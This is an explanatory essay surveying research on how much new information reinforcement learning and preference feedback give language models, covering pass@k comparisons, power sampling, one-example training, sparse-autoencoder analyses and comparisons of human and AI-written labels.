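A model's own text can be surprising too, but by the data processing inequality it adds no information about the world. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning. When a model attempts a problem k times, only the rewards contain information relevant to the task, and that information is at most k times the entropy of one reward.

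Written messages can carry a lot of information, but developers can easily waste it. If a developer converts a user's complaint into a thumbs-down and trains on that with a policy-gradient method, the model receives at most the information in the thumbs-down. Methods that learn from follow-up messages must use the words themselves to get more.

### Few bits, aimed at the task

These counts make reinforcement learning look very inefficient. Ord assumes that a reasonable attempt length for a hard reasoning problem is 10,000 tokens, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. He guesses a million tokens per attempt for software tasks that take a person an hour or more. He concludes that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning has cut the information available to a model per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

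Ord notes that his figures are maximums, and that a model may not absorb all the information a method makes available. A reward with partial credit could carry more than one bit. Information about whether an attempt succeeded is also nearly always useful, whereas much of the information from pretraining concerns the exact wording of hastily written comments.

In July 2026 a blogger and machine-learning researcher who writes as Beren expanded that last caveat into a full reply. Reinforcement learning often takes a language model from barely able to do a task to nearly perfect at it within a few hundred or thousand training steps. Gains can be visible after as few as ten steps, in which pretraining would achieve nothing. Beren explains that pretraining supplies many bits about predicting text, which is only loosely related to succeeding at any particular task, while each bit of reward is about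 exactly what the developer wants.

Beren's main evidence is a comparison with another method, where developers collect a model's own successful attempts and train it to predict every token in them. This method uses the same text and gives a training signal at every token, but Beren says the results are worse. Beren gives no measurements for this and calls the post speculative. This may also be less of a paradox than it seems from the number of tokens, because the model wrote the attempts itself. The only outside information is which attempts passed, which is again at most one bit per attempt.

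Morris and colleagues provide the measurements. They wanted to know how small a change to the weights could be and still teach a model to reason better, so they devised a version of LoRA that can shrink to a single trained number. It changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W, and the P's are fixed random matrices. Only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ are trained, and many layers can share them. Training 13 such numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Training 120 raised it to 95%, and training just one gave a gain of about 4%. One number cannot store a method for solving word problems, so it must be adjusting how the model uses methods it already has.

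The run used 7,500 training problems, each attempted four times in each of three passes. Those 90,000 attempts yielded up to 90,000 bits of reward. The finished update consisted of thirteen 16-bit numbers, which hold 208 bits. So an update that retained at most about 0.23% of what the rewards could have conveyed was enough to adapt the model.

When trained on written solutions instead, the model reached only 83% with 13 trained parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that a written solution doesn't show which features matter, so the model has to store the incidental details along with the useful ones. Rewards separate the two, because over many attempts only the features that matter correlate with success. This fits Beren's account, but Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is confounded. The model did not write the solutions itself, so the two methods differed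 in the source of the text as well as in the training signal.

Other facts also limit what the 26-byte result shows. The starting model had already been through post-training. In the paper's other experiments, which used a different training and evaluation setup, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before any further training, so some of the gain from 76% may have come from learning how to present an answer. Qwen models also needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Schulman and his colleagues used Llama for their main experiments partly to avoid that problem.

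Beren thinks reinforcement learning works when the behaviour a developer wants is only a few bits away from what the base model already does, but that it could never teach a model language from scratch. That is why developers now often first train the model to predict text in examples resembling the target task, so that some of its attempts succeed by the time reinforcement learning begins. Ord similarly expects reinforcement learning to produce deep ability in the tasks developers train on, but less of the breadth that came with pretraining.

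### How little a pretrained model needs

The idea that pretrained models are close to many useful behaviours became prominent in 2023, when *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* showed that training on only 1,000 example conversations could turn a base model into a strong assistant. The paper proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that later training only has to teach a model the style and format to use with people. Other researchers supported the hypothesis by adapting models with changes to very few weights, or with only a good prompt.

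Vergara-Browne and colleagues use program length to measure how much information a model contains about a task, and the same measure can compare a thousand conversations, a million weights and a page of instructions. A *task* here is a set of possible inputs, with a probability for each, and a rule for scoring outputs. Its *complexity* at performance δ is the length in bits of the shortest program whose average score is at least δ. Its *conditional complexity* is that length when the program can use a given model's weights without counting them toward its length. The hypothesis is then that many practically important tasks are very complex without a pretrained model and much less complex with one.

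No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so they wrote programs that work and measured those. A program's length is the size of its Python script plus the size of any data or weights stored with it. Software libraries don't count. They tried three kinds of program:

- A prompt program stores some worked examples and places them before each new question. The script takes 3,704 bits.
- A training program stores a larger set of examples and fine-tunes the model on them before it answers anything. The script takes 2,832 bits.
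- An adapter program stores a set of trained LoRA weights, usually at 16 bits each. The script takes 8,376 bits.

The programs store text using *arithmetic coding*, a compression method in which a passage with probability P under the model takes up about log₂(1/P) bits, so more predictable text takes up less space. Training programs compress each batch of examples using the model already trained on the earlier batches, so later examples usually take fewer bits. The compressed length therefore roughly measures the information in the examples that the model couldn't have predicted, including, as with any written message, their exact wording.

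The pretrained models on their own solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems, but a program of only 4,358 bits brought Olmo3-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to 72.2%. The best programs of that length tend to be prompt programs, and if this was one, the script took up all but about 650 bits (80 bytes), which held the examples. On translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable rules such as "do not use commas", the models reached their best scores with programs of a little over 1.25 megabytes, compared with tens of terabytes of pretraining data.

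Other tasks required much longer programs to reach the best score. SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, reached its maximum on GSM8K only with a program of 6.2 gigabytes. But that figure is probably much too high. It is about the space needed to store all the model's weights at 16 bits each. Those weights came from fine-tuning on a dataset that the paper puts at 3 × 10⁷ bits, or less than 4 megabytes. If the training can be repeated exactly, a program containing the dataset and the training recipe would reproduce the same weights at less than a thousandth of the length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the same reasoning against an earlier proposal to measure fine-tuning by the size of the compressed change in the weights.

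They also compared models before and after their developers' own post-training. Before post-training, Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 0.6 megabytes to reach its best score on GSM8K and about 3 megabytes on IFEval. Afterwards, making the program longer than about a kilobyte hardly helped. They interpret this to mean that post-training makes abilities from pretraining much easier to reach. This may well be right, but post-training could also have put the information from the longer programs into the weights. The post-training data, 150 gigabytes for SmolLM3 and 180 gigabytes for the Olmo3 family, included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in both cases. They acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect, and they added two tasks to help separate the causes.

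### What the critics dispute

If post-training only teaches style, a model should stop improving after a small number of examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that it often doesn't. They fitted performance P to the amount of fine-tuning data D with the curve P = aD^(1/b). With their fitted values for Llama-3-8B, ten times as much data multiplies the maths score by 1.35 and the score for answering questions that combine several facts by about the same. For coding, and for one of two tests of following instructions, it multiplies the score by only 1.10 to 1.12. So the hypothesis does better on some tasks than on others. (A curve like this can't continue forever, since no score can exceed 100%.)

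In a later summary of more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs, Raghavendra reports that a small amount of fine-tuning teaches a base model to reason in steps, whether or not the steps are right. More examples keep helping, but each adds little for its cost. In the same summary, preference training provides a weaker signal per sample. It works better on a model that has already learned to reason in steps, because the signal can then go towards accuracy.

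Lambert objects to the word "superficial" more than to the idea that post-training draws on what pretraining supplied. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, he says *LIMA* got some important intuitions right. But according to his publisher, Manning, a chapter of his book argues that it is misleading to describe alignment as mostly a matter of style that a few examples can teach. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to the book, Lambert argues that style can't easily be separated from content, and that well-executed RLHF raises scores on widely used tests. He also prints two answers to the same question from one family of models, before and after preference training. The second is longer and more structured but contains similar information. He also warns that developers have often used these methods to improve chat ratings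 at the expense of mathematics and coding.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the critics and supporters have been talking about different levels of performance, since a task can take little information to do fairly well but a great deal to do as well as possible. On GSM8K, a 151-kilobyte program brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4%, and none of their longer programs did much better, so saturating the task may take far more information. They also answer Chen and colleagues, who in 2025 counted knowledge as superficial only if a model could use it after retraining just its output layer. By that standard, learning to solve GSM8K problems is not superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that retraining only the output layer gives long, inaccurate programs, and they see no reason to define superficiality by a method that performs so poorly.

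The reply deals with the objection about saturation, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. The revised version requires a "relatively small" program and a "relatively high" score, and the paper deliberately sets no threshold for either. The remaining empirical question is how quickly performance rises with program length on each task, and Raghavendra's curves and the program lengths are largely compatible on this.

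### Why a small number doesn't settle where the bits came from

Counted only in bits, the supply of feedback looks sufficient for a good deal of adaptation. At 0.36 bits per preference label, the 4,358-bit program corresponds to about 12,000 labels, and the 151-kilobyte one to about 3.3 million. But a bit from a label isn't interchangeable with a bit of a program, because labels overlap and many concern details that don't affect the task. The programs come from a search that has already discarded unneeded information, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program, not the data and computation used to find it.

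The difference can be large. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses it deliberately, because its guarantees about performance on new problems are stronger when the update to the model is small. As the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) describes the method, developers first train a large teacher with no limit on the number of trained parameters, then use its token-by-token guidance to train a student with very few. The teacher can explore without limit, as long as the final result compresses to a few kilobytes. So an update of a few kilobytes doesn't mean that a few kilobytes of feedback would have been enough to find it.

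The estimates are also only upper limits on a task's conditional complexity, because a program shorter than the one measured may exist. Measuring how much the model itself contributed would require knowing the length of the shortest program that does the task without any model, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

Even an exact figure for the program's length would not show whether the corpus contained the information in it. A short program shows that the weights already held most of what the task requires, but someone still had to supply the program. Suppose the task is to help colleagues deploy software to the staging server, which requires understanding their questions, writing working scripts, and using the right port, library and access key. This would take an enormous program without a language model, but with one it might take only a short script and a prompt that gives the port,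 the team's preference for pandas and the 128-bit key. By the paper's definition, the model is highly adaptable to this task, even though neither the key nor the state of the port was in the corpus.

A few kilobytes can also hold many facts if they store nothing else. A four-digit telephone extension takes about 13.3 bits, so 151 kilobytes would be enough for the extensions of 90,000 employees.

Conversely, a large number of bits needn't be new to the corpus, or even come from people. For IFEval, Vergara-Browne and colleagues had no ready-made example answers, so they took 15,000 instructions from an existing dataset and had a version of Olmo3-32B write ten answers to each. They used an automatic check to remove answers that broke the rules, then removed duplicates, which left 37,000 examples. Apart from the instructions and the rules for checking them, everything the adapted models learned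 from those examples came from another language model.

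## Whether reward training adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

A small update can greatly improve a pretrained model, but the size of the update doesn't show whether the model could already do the task some of the time. Researchers check this by giving the model many attempts at the same problems before and after reward training. If the model already solved the problems in some attempts before that training, the training probably made an existing ability more reliable.

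### What pass@k measures

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the easy one on 20% of its attempts and the hard one on 2%. Training raises its success rate on the easy problem to 90% but lowers its rate on the hard one to 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Expected pass@k before training | Expected pass@k after training |
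|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 82% |

The trained model looks four times as good with one attempt, but the original model is far ahead with a hundred. The natural reading of this crossover is that training moved probability towards answers the model could already give and away from some others. The trained model can still solve the hard problem, though, with a 63% chance of doing so in 1,000 attempts.

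Drawing exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate, so researchers draw more and average over every possible set of k. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, 64 of the 120 possible sets of three contain at least one correct answer, so the estimate of pass@3 is 53%.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on a large scale in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Other researchers had trained these models on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

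The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. Two models trained with stronger recipes led their base models by up to nearly 30 points with one attempt on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but the base models overtook them too with more attempts. The pattern was similar for programming and for maths problems with images, although the starting models for those tasks had already had some post-training.

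The two versions also solved largely the same problems. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once before training and 19 afterwards, and all 19 were among the original 23. In a stretch of about fifty programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including 19 that the starting model had also solved. The one problem that only the trained model solved could show a new ability or bad luck in the starting model's samples.

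Yue and colleagues got less one-sided results when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with six different algorithms. At 256 attempts, all six trained models still scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems from MATH (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). On unseen problems from the training source, three scored slightly higher than the base model and three slightly lower. These differences are too small to show that training either expanded or narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

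The narrowing appeared with longer training. Between 150 and 450 steps of GRPO, the success rate per attempt on those unseen problems rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. The base model's figures were 10.2% and 69.1%. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, to make its answers as varied as the base model's, recovered only part of the loss.

### Lucky guesses

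Pass@k scores only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would get at least one correct answer on about 64% of problems. Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 attempts per problem on this competition, so their results at the highest values of k mean little without checking the reasoning.

The researchers checked whether the models had reached correct answers by guessing. They removed the AIME problems that the base model could occasionally get right without reasoning, which left 18. Among the hardest of these, with success rates below 5%, the base model solved seven. The researchers found at least one valid derivation for five of the seven, found none for one, and couldn't decide about the last. The trained model solved six, four of them with a valid derivation. On the hardest GSM8K problems,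 the base model had valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing therefore explains little of the GSM8K result, but the AIME sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. The programming results also help rule out guessing, because a program is unlikely to pass a whole set of unit tests by luck.

Deciding what counts as valid isn't easy either. Yue and colleagues print one of the base model's AIME solutions as an example of correct reasoning. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items, and the model sets up the right equation. It then adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and calculates 437 plus twice 234 as 805 instead of 905. The model clearly had the right method, but it reached the correct answer, 73, only because the two errors happened to cancel out.

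Another problem with counting rare successes is that they are of little use unless someone can identify them. A model that finds a valid solution once in 1,000 attempts is useful to a programmer who can run unit tests on all 1,000, but nearly useless to someone who asks once and can't check the reply. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and use pass@k only to locate the limits of what a model can do. But a model that usually gives the right answer must also have a way of telling which answer to give, so it matters whether the base model already had that too.

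### Finding the better answers without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, found that reward training largely makes existing abilities reliable. They did not train the models further and changed only how they drew answers, favouring those the models already rated as more probable. Their method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, usually the fourth, then rescales the results so they sum to one.

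This differs from the common practice of sampling at low temperature, which does the same thing one token at a time. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. The first beginning has only one continuation, and the complete answer has a probability of 44%. The second has two continuations, and each complete answer has a probability of 28%. Ordinary sampling picks the second beginning 56% of the time, and squaring the probabilities of the beginnings raises this to 62%. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers instead makes the first beginning more likely, at 55%, because it leads to the most probable answer.

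Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the new distribution. Their program writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It then keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the model assigns to the old and new versions. It repeats this ten times for every 192 tokens, so an answer of average length requires generating nearly nine times as many tokens as usual.

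The table shows the percentage of problems solved with a single final answer. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
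| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the two Qwen models on MATH500, power sampling achieved about 86% of the gain from GRPO, and low temperature alone achieved more than half. This is stronger evidence for reweighting than a high pass@k, because power sampling produced a single answer without an answer key, using only the model's existing probabilities.

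The wins on HumanEval are less impressive than they look because HumanEval tests programming and the GRPO models had trained only on mathematics. The Phi run was also poor, barely improving the model's maths and making its programming worse. The results therefore show that sampling can come close to these particular training runs, but not that it would match a well-tuned run on the task being tested.

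### Training on one problem

If the base model already has most of the necessary abilities, training shouldn't require many problems. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, sampling 1,024 attempts at it in every step. Its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems that included this one.

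Several other problems worked nearly as well. In one, the model must find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. This wasn't hard for the model, which answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of its attempts before any training. The exact answer is about 12.699, but the dataset's answer key lists 12.8. Wang and colleagues used this problem to test how much the content of the reward mattered.

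| Training on the sail problem | Best MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 36.0 |
| Reward for 12.8, the answer in the dataset | 74.8 |
| Reward for 12.7, the more accurate answer | 73.4 |
| Reward for 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gave | 57.0 |
| Reward for 929725, an absurd answer | 64.4 |
| No reward, only an entropy bonus and two standard penalties | 65.4 |

The entropy bonus encourages a model to spread its probability over more continuations, regardless of which answers are right. The run without any reward still gained about three quarters as much as the best run, so most of the improvement didn't need information about correctness. Some of it did, since a sensible reward added about 9 more points, and rewarding a wrong answer that the model could reach was worse than giving no reward.

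Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement to the model learning to present its answers properly, both when it trained on the sail problem and when it trained on all 1,209 problems. In one printed example, the untrained model repeats the word "Highlight" and never gives an answer. A model with fewer such failures has less to gain this way. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for example, improved only from 40.8% to 45.8% after training on the sail problem, and to 43.2% after training on all 1,209.

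### Looking inside the model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for the effects of training inside the network using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, ideally each with a recognisable meaning. Separate autoencoders for each stage of training would produce features that don't match up, so they trained a single one on activity from the base model and all its later checkpoints, which let them follow the same feature throughout training.

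In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, most of the change was in about ten features near the model's output. The features that grew stronger responded to things like arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas. Those that grew weaker had more to do with the content of the problems.

The scores were consistent with this explanation. The reward required both a correct number and a particular format, such as an answer tag. In one GSM8K example, the untrained model found the correct answer, 7, but failed because it left out the tag. Adding the strengthened features to the untrained model's activity raised its score under this rule from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. When format was ignored, the trained model scored only slightly higher than the untrained one, 30.8% to 27.5%.

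Du and colleagues also tested whether the base model could already solve problems that it seemed to solve only after training. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they collected 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token (greedy decoding), and that the trained model got right. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, and at least one answer to every problem was correct.

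This result is less decisive than it sounds. The base model already solved these problems on 23.5% of its attempts, so 64 attempts would almost certainly include a success. The experiment shows that one greedy answer is a poor measure of what a model can do. It provides little evidence about harder problems, where a base model might succeed once in a million attempts or never.

### What longer training and longer tasks can add

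Other researchers think reward training does more than this. Du and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025), which reports that prolonged training can expand the range of problems a model can solve. Such claims are also hard to test, because no number of failures proves that a base model can't solve a problem. If it fails 1,024 times in a row, one can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 0.3%. Still, if training raised that rate to 50%, the improvement would be at least 170-fold, which for most users would be practically the same as a new ability.

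Du and colleagues found some benefit from longer training. Their first runs had stopped improving because the training schedule kept shrinking the updates. After 2,000 more steps with updates of constant size, the model answered 40.8% of problems correctly, ignoring the wrapper, compared with 30.0% for the base model. They consider this a modest improvement in reasoning, but it is uncertain. The error margins in their related tests imply a sample of 120 problems. If this test was the same size, the gain amounts to 13 problems, and the 95% intervals (roughly 23% to 39% and 32% to 50%) overlap. The figures are also averages over attempts, not pass@k, so they can't show whether the base model could already solve the extra problems occasionally.

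The better evidence that training changed more than formatting comes from a small set of features involved in arithmetic. Removing these from the trained model's activity cut its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features made almost no difference. The arithmetic features were also active in the base model on the rare occasions when it solved a hard problem, but they faded as it wrote, whereas in the trained model they stayed active. Forcing them on in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points gained from training, so the trained model must also have learned something about when and how to use them.

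A more general argument is that greater reliability at individual skills can amount to a new ability on tasks that combine many of them. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right half the time, and training raises this to 95%. On a ten-step task, its chance of getting every step right rises from 1 in 1,024 to 60%. The base model would probably succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts, so training seems to have made an existing ability more reliable. On a thirty-step task of the same kind, the chance rises from about one in a billion to 21%. The base model would not succeed in any realistic number of attempts, so the same improvement looks like a new ability. A model that learns to combine familiar skills could thus do things its base model never does in practice, though short test problems are poorly suited to showing this.

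Yue and colleagues don't think the ceiling they found applies to reinforcement learning in general. They point out that Go-playing systems trained this way kept improving without an obvious limit. Language models have vastly more possible moves, and most answers that stray far from what pretraining made likely are nonsense, so training penalises them. Better exploration, or tasks in which the model acts repeatedly and sees the results, might get past the ceiling. Their experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger training runs behind today's leading systems.

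The conflicting results seem to depend partly on the task. Du and colleagues found that putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's GSM8K accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached after training. On MATH500, the same method raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while training raised it to 61.4%. Prompting therefore achieved almost all of the gain from training on the easier test, but only about a third of it on the harder one.

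The effect of training also depends on the starting model. In the same experiments, training improved reasoning by 10 to 15 points in a maths model that hadn't been through post-training, but did little for a version that had.

The effect of training length is harder to interpret. Du and colleagues found that about 86% of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly. This would explain why short runs seem to teach little except format. But in the 450-step run by Yue and colleagues, longer training reduced the share of problems the model could solve in many attempts. The two findings are compatible, since a model can improve on average while losing the ability to solve some of the hardest problems. Neither explains why *ProRL* found that training expanded the range of problems a model could solve. The training method may matter. Du and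 colleagues cite work showing that rewarding successes makes a model's answers less varied, while penalising failures preserves their variety. Yue and colleagues found that sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 slightly improved pass@k, and that adding a KL penalty made it much worse at 128 attempts.

### What carries over to human feedback

Nearly all of these experiments used verifiable rewards. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, conclude that reward training based on human judgments differs mainly in what the reward represents and much less in the structure of the algorithm. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, make a similar distinction between the source of the reward, which determines which answers score well, and the algorithm, which determines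 how those scores change the model.

The algorithm's limits should therefore apply to human feedback too. For example, it can't reinforce an answer the model never writes. The model's answers may also become less varied as training continues. In mathematics, this can leave the model unable to solve a few hard problems it could solve before. Training on human preferences could similarly make it stop giving answers that only a minority of users want, though these experiments didn't test that.

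The findings about the reward's content don't carry over to human feedback. The answer to a maths problem follows from the problem, so a verdict on it gives the model only information it could in principle have worked out. This is why a model can improve so much with an entropy bonus or a different way of sampling. But a person's verdict may depend on facts the model couldn't work out by reasoning, such as which port the staging server accepts.

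Pass@k can't show whether training supplied such a fact, because it measures only whether the model can write the right answer. If the model writes each of the eight versions of the deployment script with equal probability, 32 attempts will include the right one 98.6% of the time, even if the model has been given no information about the server.

Power sampling is a better test. Eight equally probable scripts stay equally probable when raised to any power, so the method would choose among them at random. If power sampling matches a trained model, the reward's content probably wasn't needed. A failure may mean that the reward supplied something the model lacked, but the sampling method could also have failed for other reasons. Karan and Du came closest to trying this with preferences when they used AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges how helpful answers are. Power sampling beat GRPO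 on it for all three models, but the GRPO models had been trained on mathematics. A fair test would compare power sampling with a model trained on people's preferences about the same kind of request.

People can also avoid the limits of scoring by writing training material themselves. Yue and colleagues tested a version of this in which a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, did the writing. The model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tried. The written solutions contained approaches that the base model rarely or never produced, and it could learn from them without first finding those approaches itself.

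## Whether a model could have produced the feedback itself

If a model can already predict what a person will say about its answer, the person's reply gives it no new information. To test this, some researchers replace the person with a language model that picks the better answer or plays the user, and check whether the results get worse. Others ask a model to improve an answer with and without a user's comment, and compare the two revisions.

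### Labels written by a model

According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), Bai and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback in 2022. A language model replaced people in labelling which answers were less harmful, but people still labelled which were more helpful.

Early results suggested that AI feedback could replace human feedback, at least on ordinary tasks. Liu, Shi and Sun cite work by Lee and colleagues (2024) in which AI feedback matched human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that human raters judged the results of AI feedback comparable to those of human feedback, or even better.

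Later comparisons are less even. *RLTHF* (2025) compared human labels with GPT-4o's on the same pairs of answers, so only the labels differed. The experimenters trained models with DPO on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with the starting model's. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit post summaries, GPT-4o's labels were nearly as good as human labels, with win rates of 59.2% and 60.2%. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, human labels gave a win rate of 55.7% and GPT-4o's gave 49.2%. A win rate of 50% would be a tie with the starting model, so training on GPT-4o's labels did not improve the model on HH-RLHF.

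Combining human and AI labels worked best. People labelled 6% to 7% of the comparisons, chosen by targeting, and a reward model refined on those labels then relabelled the whole dataset. Models trained on the new labels beat those trained entirely on human ones. Adding the same number of randomly chosen human labels to the AI labels worked clearly less well. So most of the human labels in these datasets seem to have been replaceable, and the useful ones were concentrated in a small part of the data.

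Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and synthetic feedback under a fixed budget. They priced a human comparison at $1.30 and a synthetic one at one to two cents. For the synthetic data, an eight-billion-parameter model generated conversations with two candidate answers each, and the larger Qwen3-32B voted 32 times on which answer was better. They trained three base models of seven or eight billion parameters on each kind of data, then used gpt-oss-20b to compare the trained models' answers with reference answers.

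Synthetic data produced most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars and then stopped helping. Human data helped little at those budgets. On helpfulness, $13,000 of human data beat the best synthetic result for two of the three base models, but on summaries it never matched the synthetic data. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, won 72% of its summary comparisons when trained on the best synthetic data and 59% when trained on $13,000 of human data.

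Synthetic data was therefore much better value per dollar, but not necessarily per label. Even $200 buys almost 20,000 synthetic comparisons on helpfulness, while $13,000 buys 10,000 human ones, so the human data that came out ahead was probably the smaller set. But the two datasets also had different questions and answers, so the experiment can't isolate the value of the human judgments. The plateau also doesn't prove that the labelling model had run out of useful information. When Olmo-3-7B's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget, the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%, which looks like a side effect of too much training.

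The human data also varied in quality. Training on one source, which infers preferences from Reddit scores, made every model less helpful. Combining human and synthetic comparisons worked no better than using the better source alone. *RLTHF* may have succeeded where combining them failed because it used people to improve the labels on a single set of answers.

Banerjee and colleagues also report a more direct measure, how well a model predicts one person's choice. Two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the judge model agreed with one of them 72% of the time and with the other 76%. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, while the judge agreed with one 78% of the time and with the other 66%. Fifty comparisons are too few to rank these figures, but the model seems to have predicted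 a person's choice about as well as another person could.

### What equal results would show

If AI labels can replace human ones on a task, the labelling model could already predict the preferences that mattered for training. This is to be expected for widely shared preferences, because its training data contains plenty of evidence of them. For example, the data already shows that people want a summary to be accurate and to mention the main point, so a label confirming this gives the model no new information.

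These comparisons are weaker evidence that the pretraining corpus alone was enough. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B both went through post-training, so their labels may reflect preferences that people supplied at that stage. People also write the instructions that labelling models follow. A clean test would need a labeller that had never been trained on human ratings, and none of these comparisons used one.

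Equal results can also hide disagreement among raters. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a model knows this exactly but knows nothing about the individual rater. Each person's label then carries 0.88 bits of information that the model could not have predicted. If the developer wants a single assistant that pleases the majority, this information doesn't matter, and a model that always picks A may be a better labeller than any one person. But if the developer also wants to serve the other 30%, a comparison scored by average win rate can't show what is lost by using the model's labels.

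Results on dialogue and Reddit summaries also tell us little about whether a model could replace specialised knowledge, such as a structural engineer's judgment of a design. Developers' spending is indirect evidence that they see a difference between human and model feedback. Lambert writes that academic work finds synthetic preference data comparable to human data, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. His chapter on preference data adds that buyers must book annotators for mathematical reasoning and coding weeks ahead, and that much other human effort now goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do. But nobody outside the laboratories knows what mix of human and AI labels the latest models use. Spending also shows only what developers believe about the labels, and Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of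 labels probably never reach a final model.

### Models that play the user

Feedback in conversation is harder to imitate than a choice between two answers, because the simulator has to decide what to say and when. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users and the people all dealt with the same AI agent, which handled airline bookings and retail orders. The researchers combined four aspects of behaviour with the agent's success rate and the users' ratings to form an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0 when compared with people, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

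The simulators were easier for the agent to deal with than people were. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulators gave more details at once and were less likely to blame the agent when things went wrong. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's overall performance by 18% of the rating scale.

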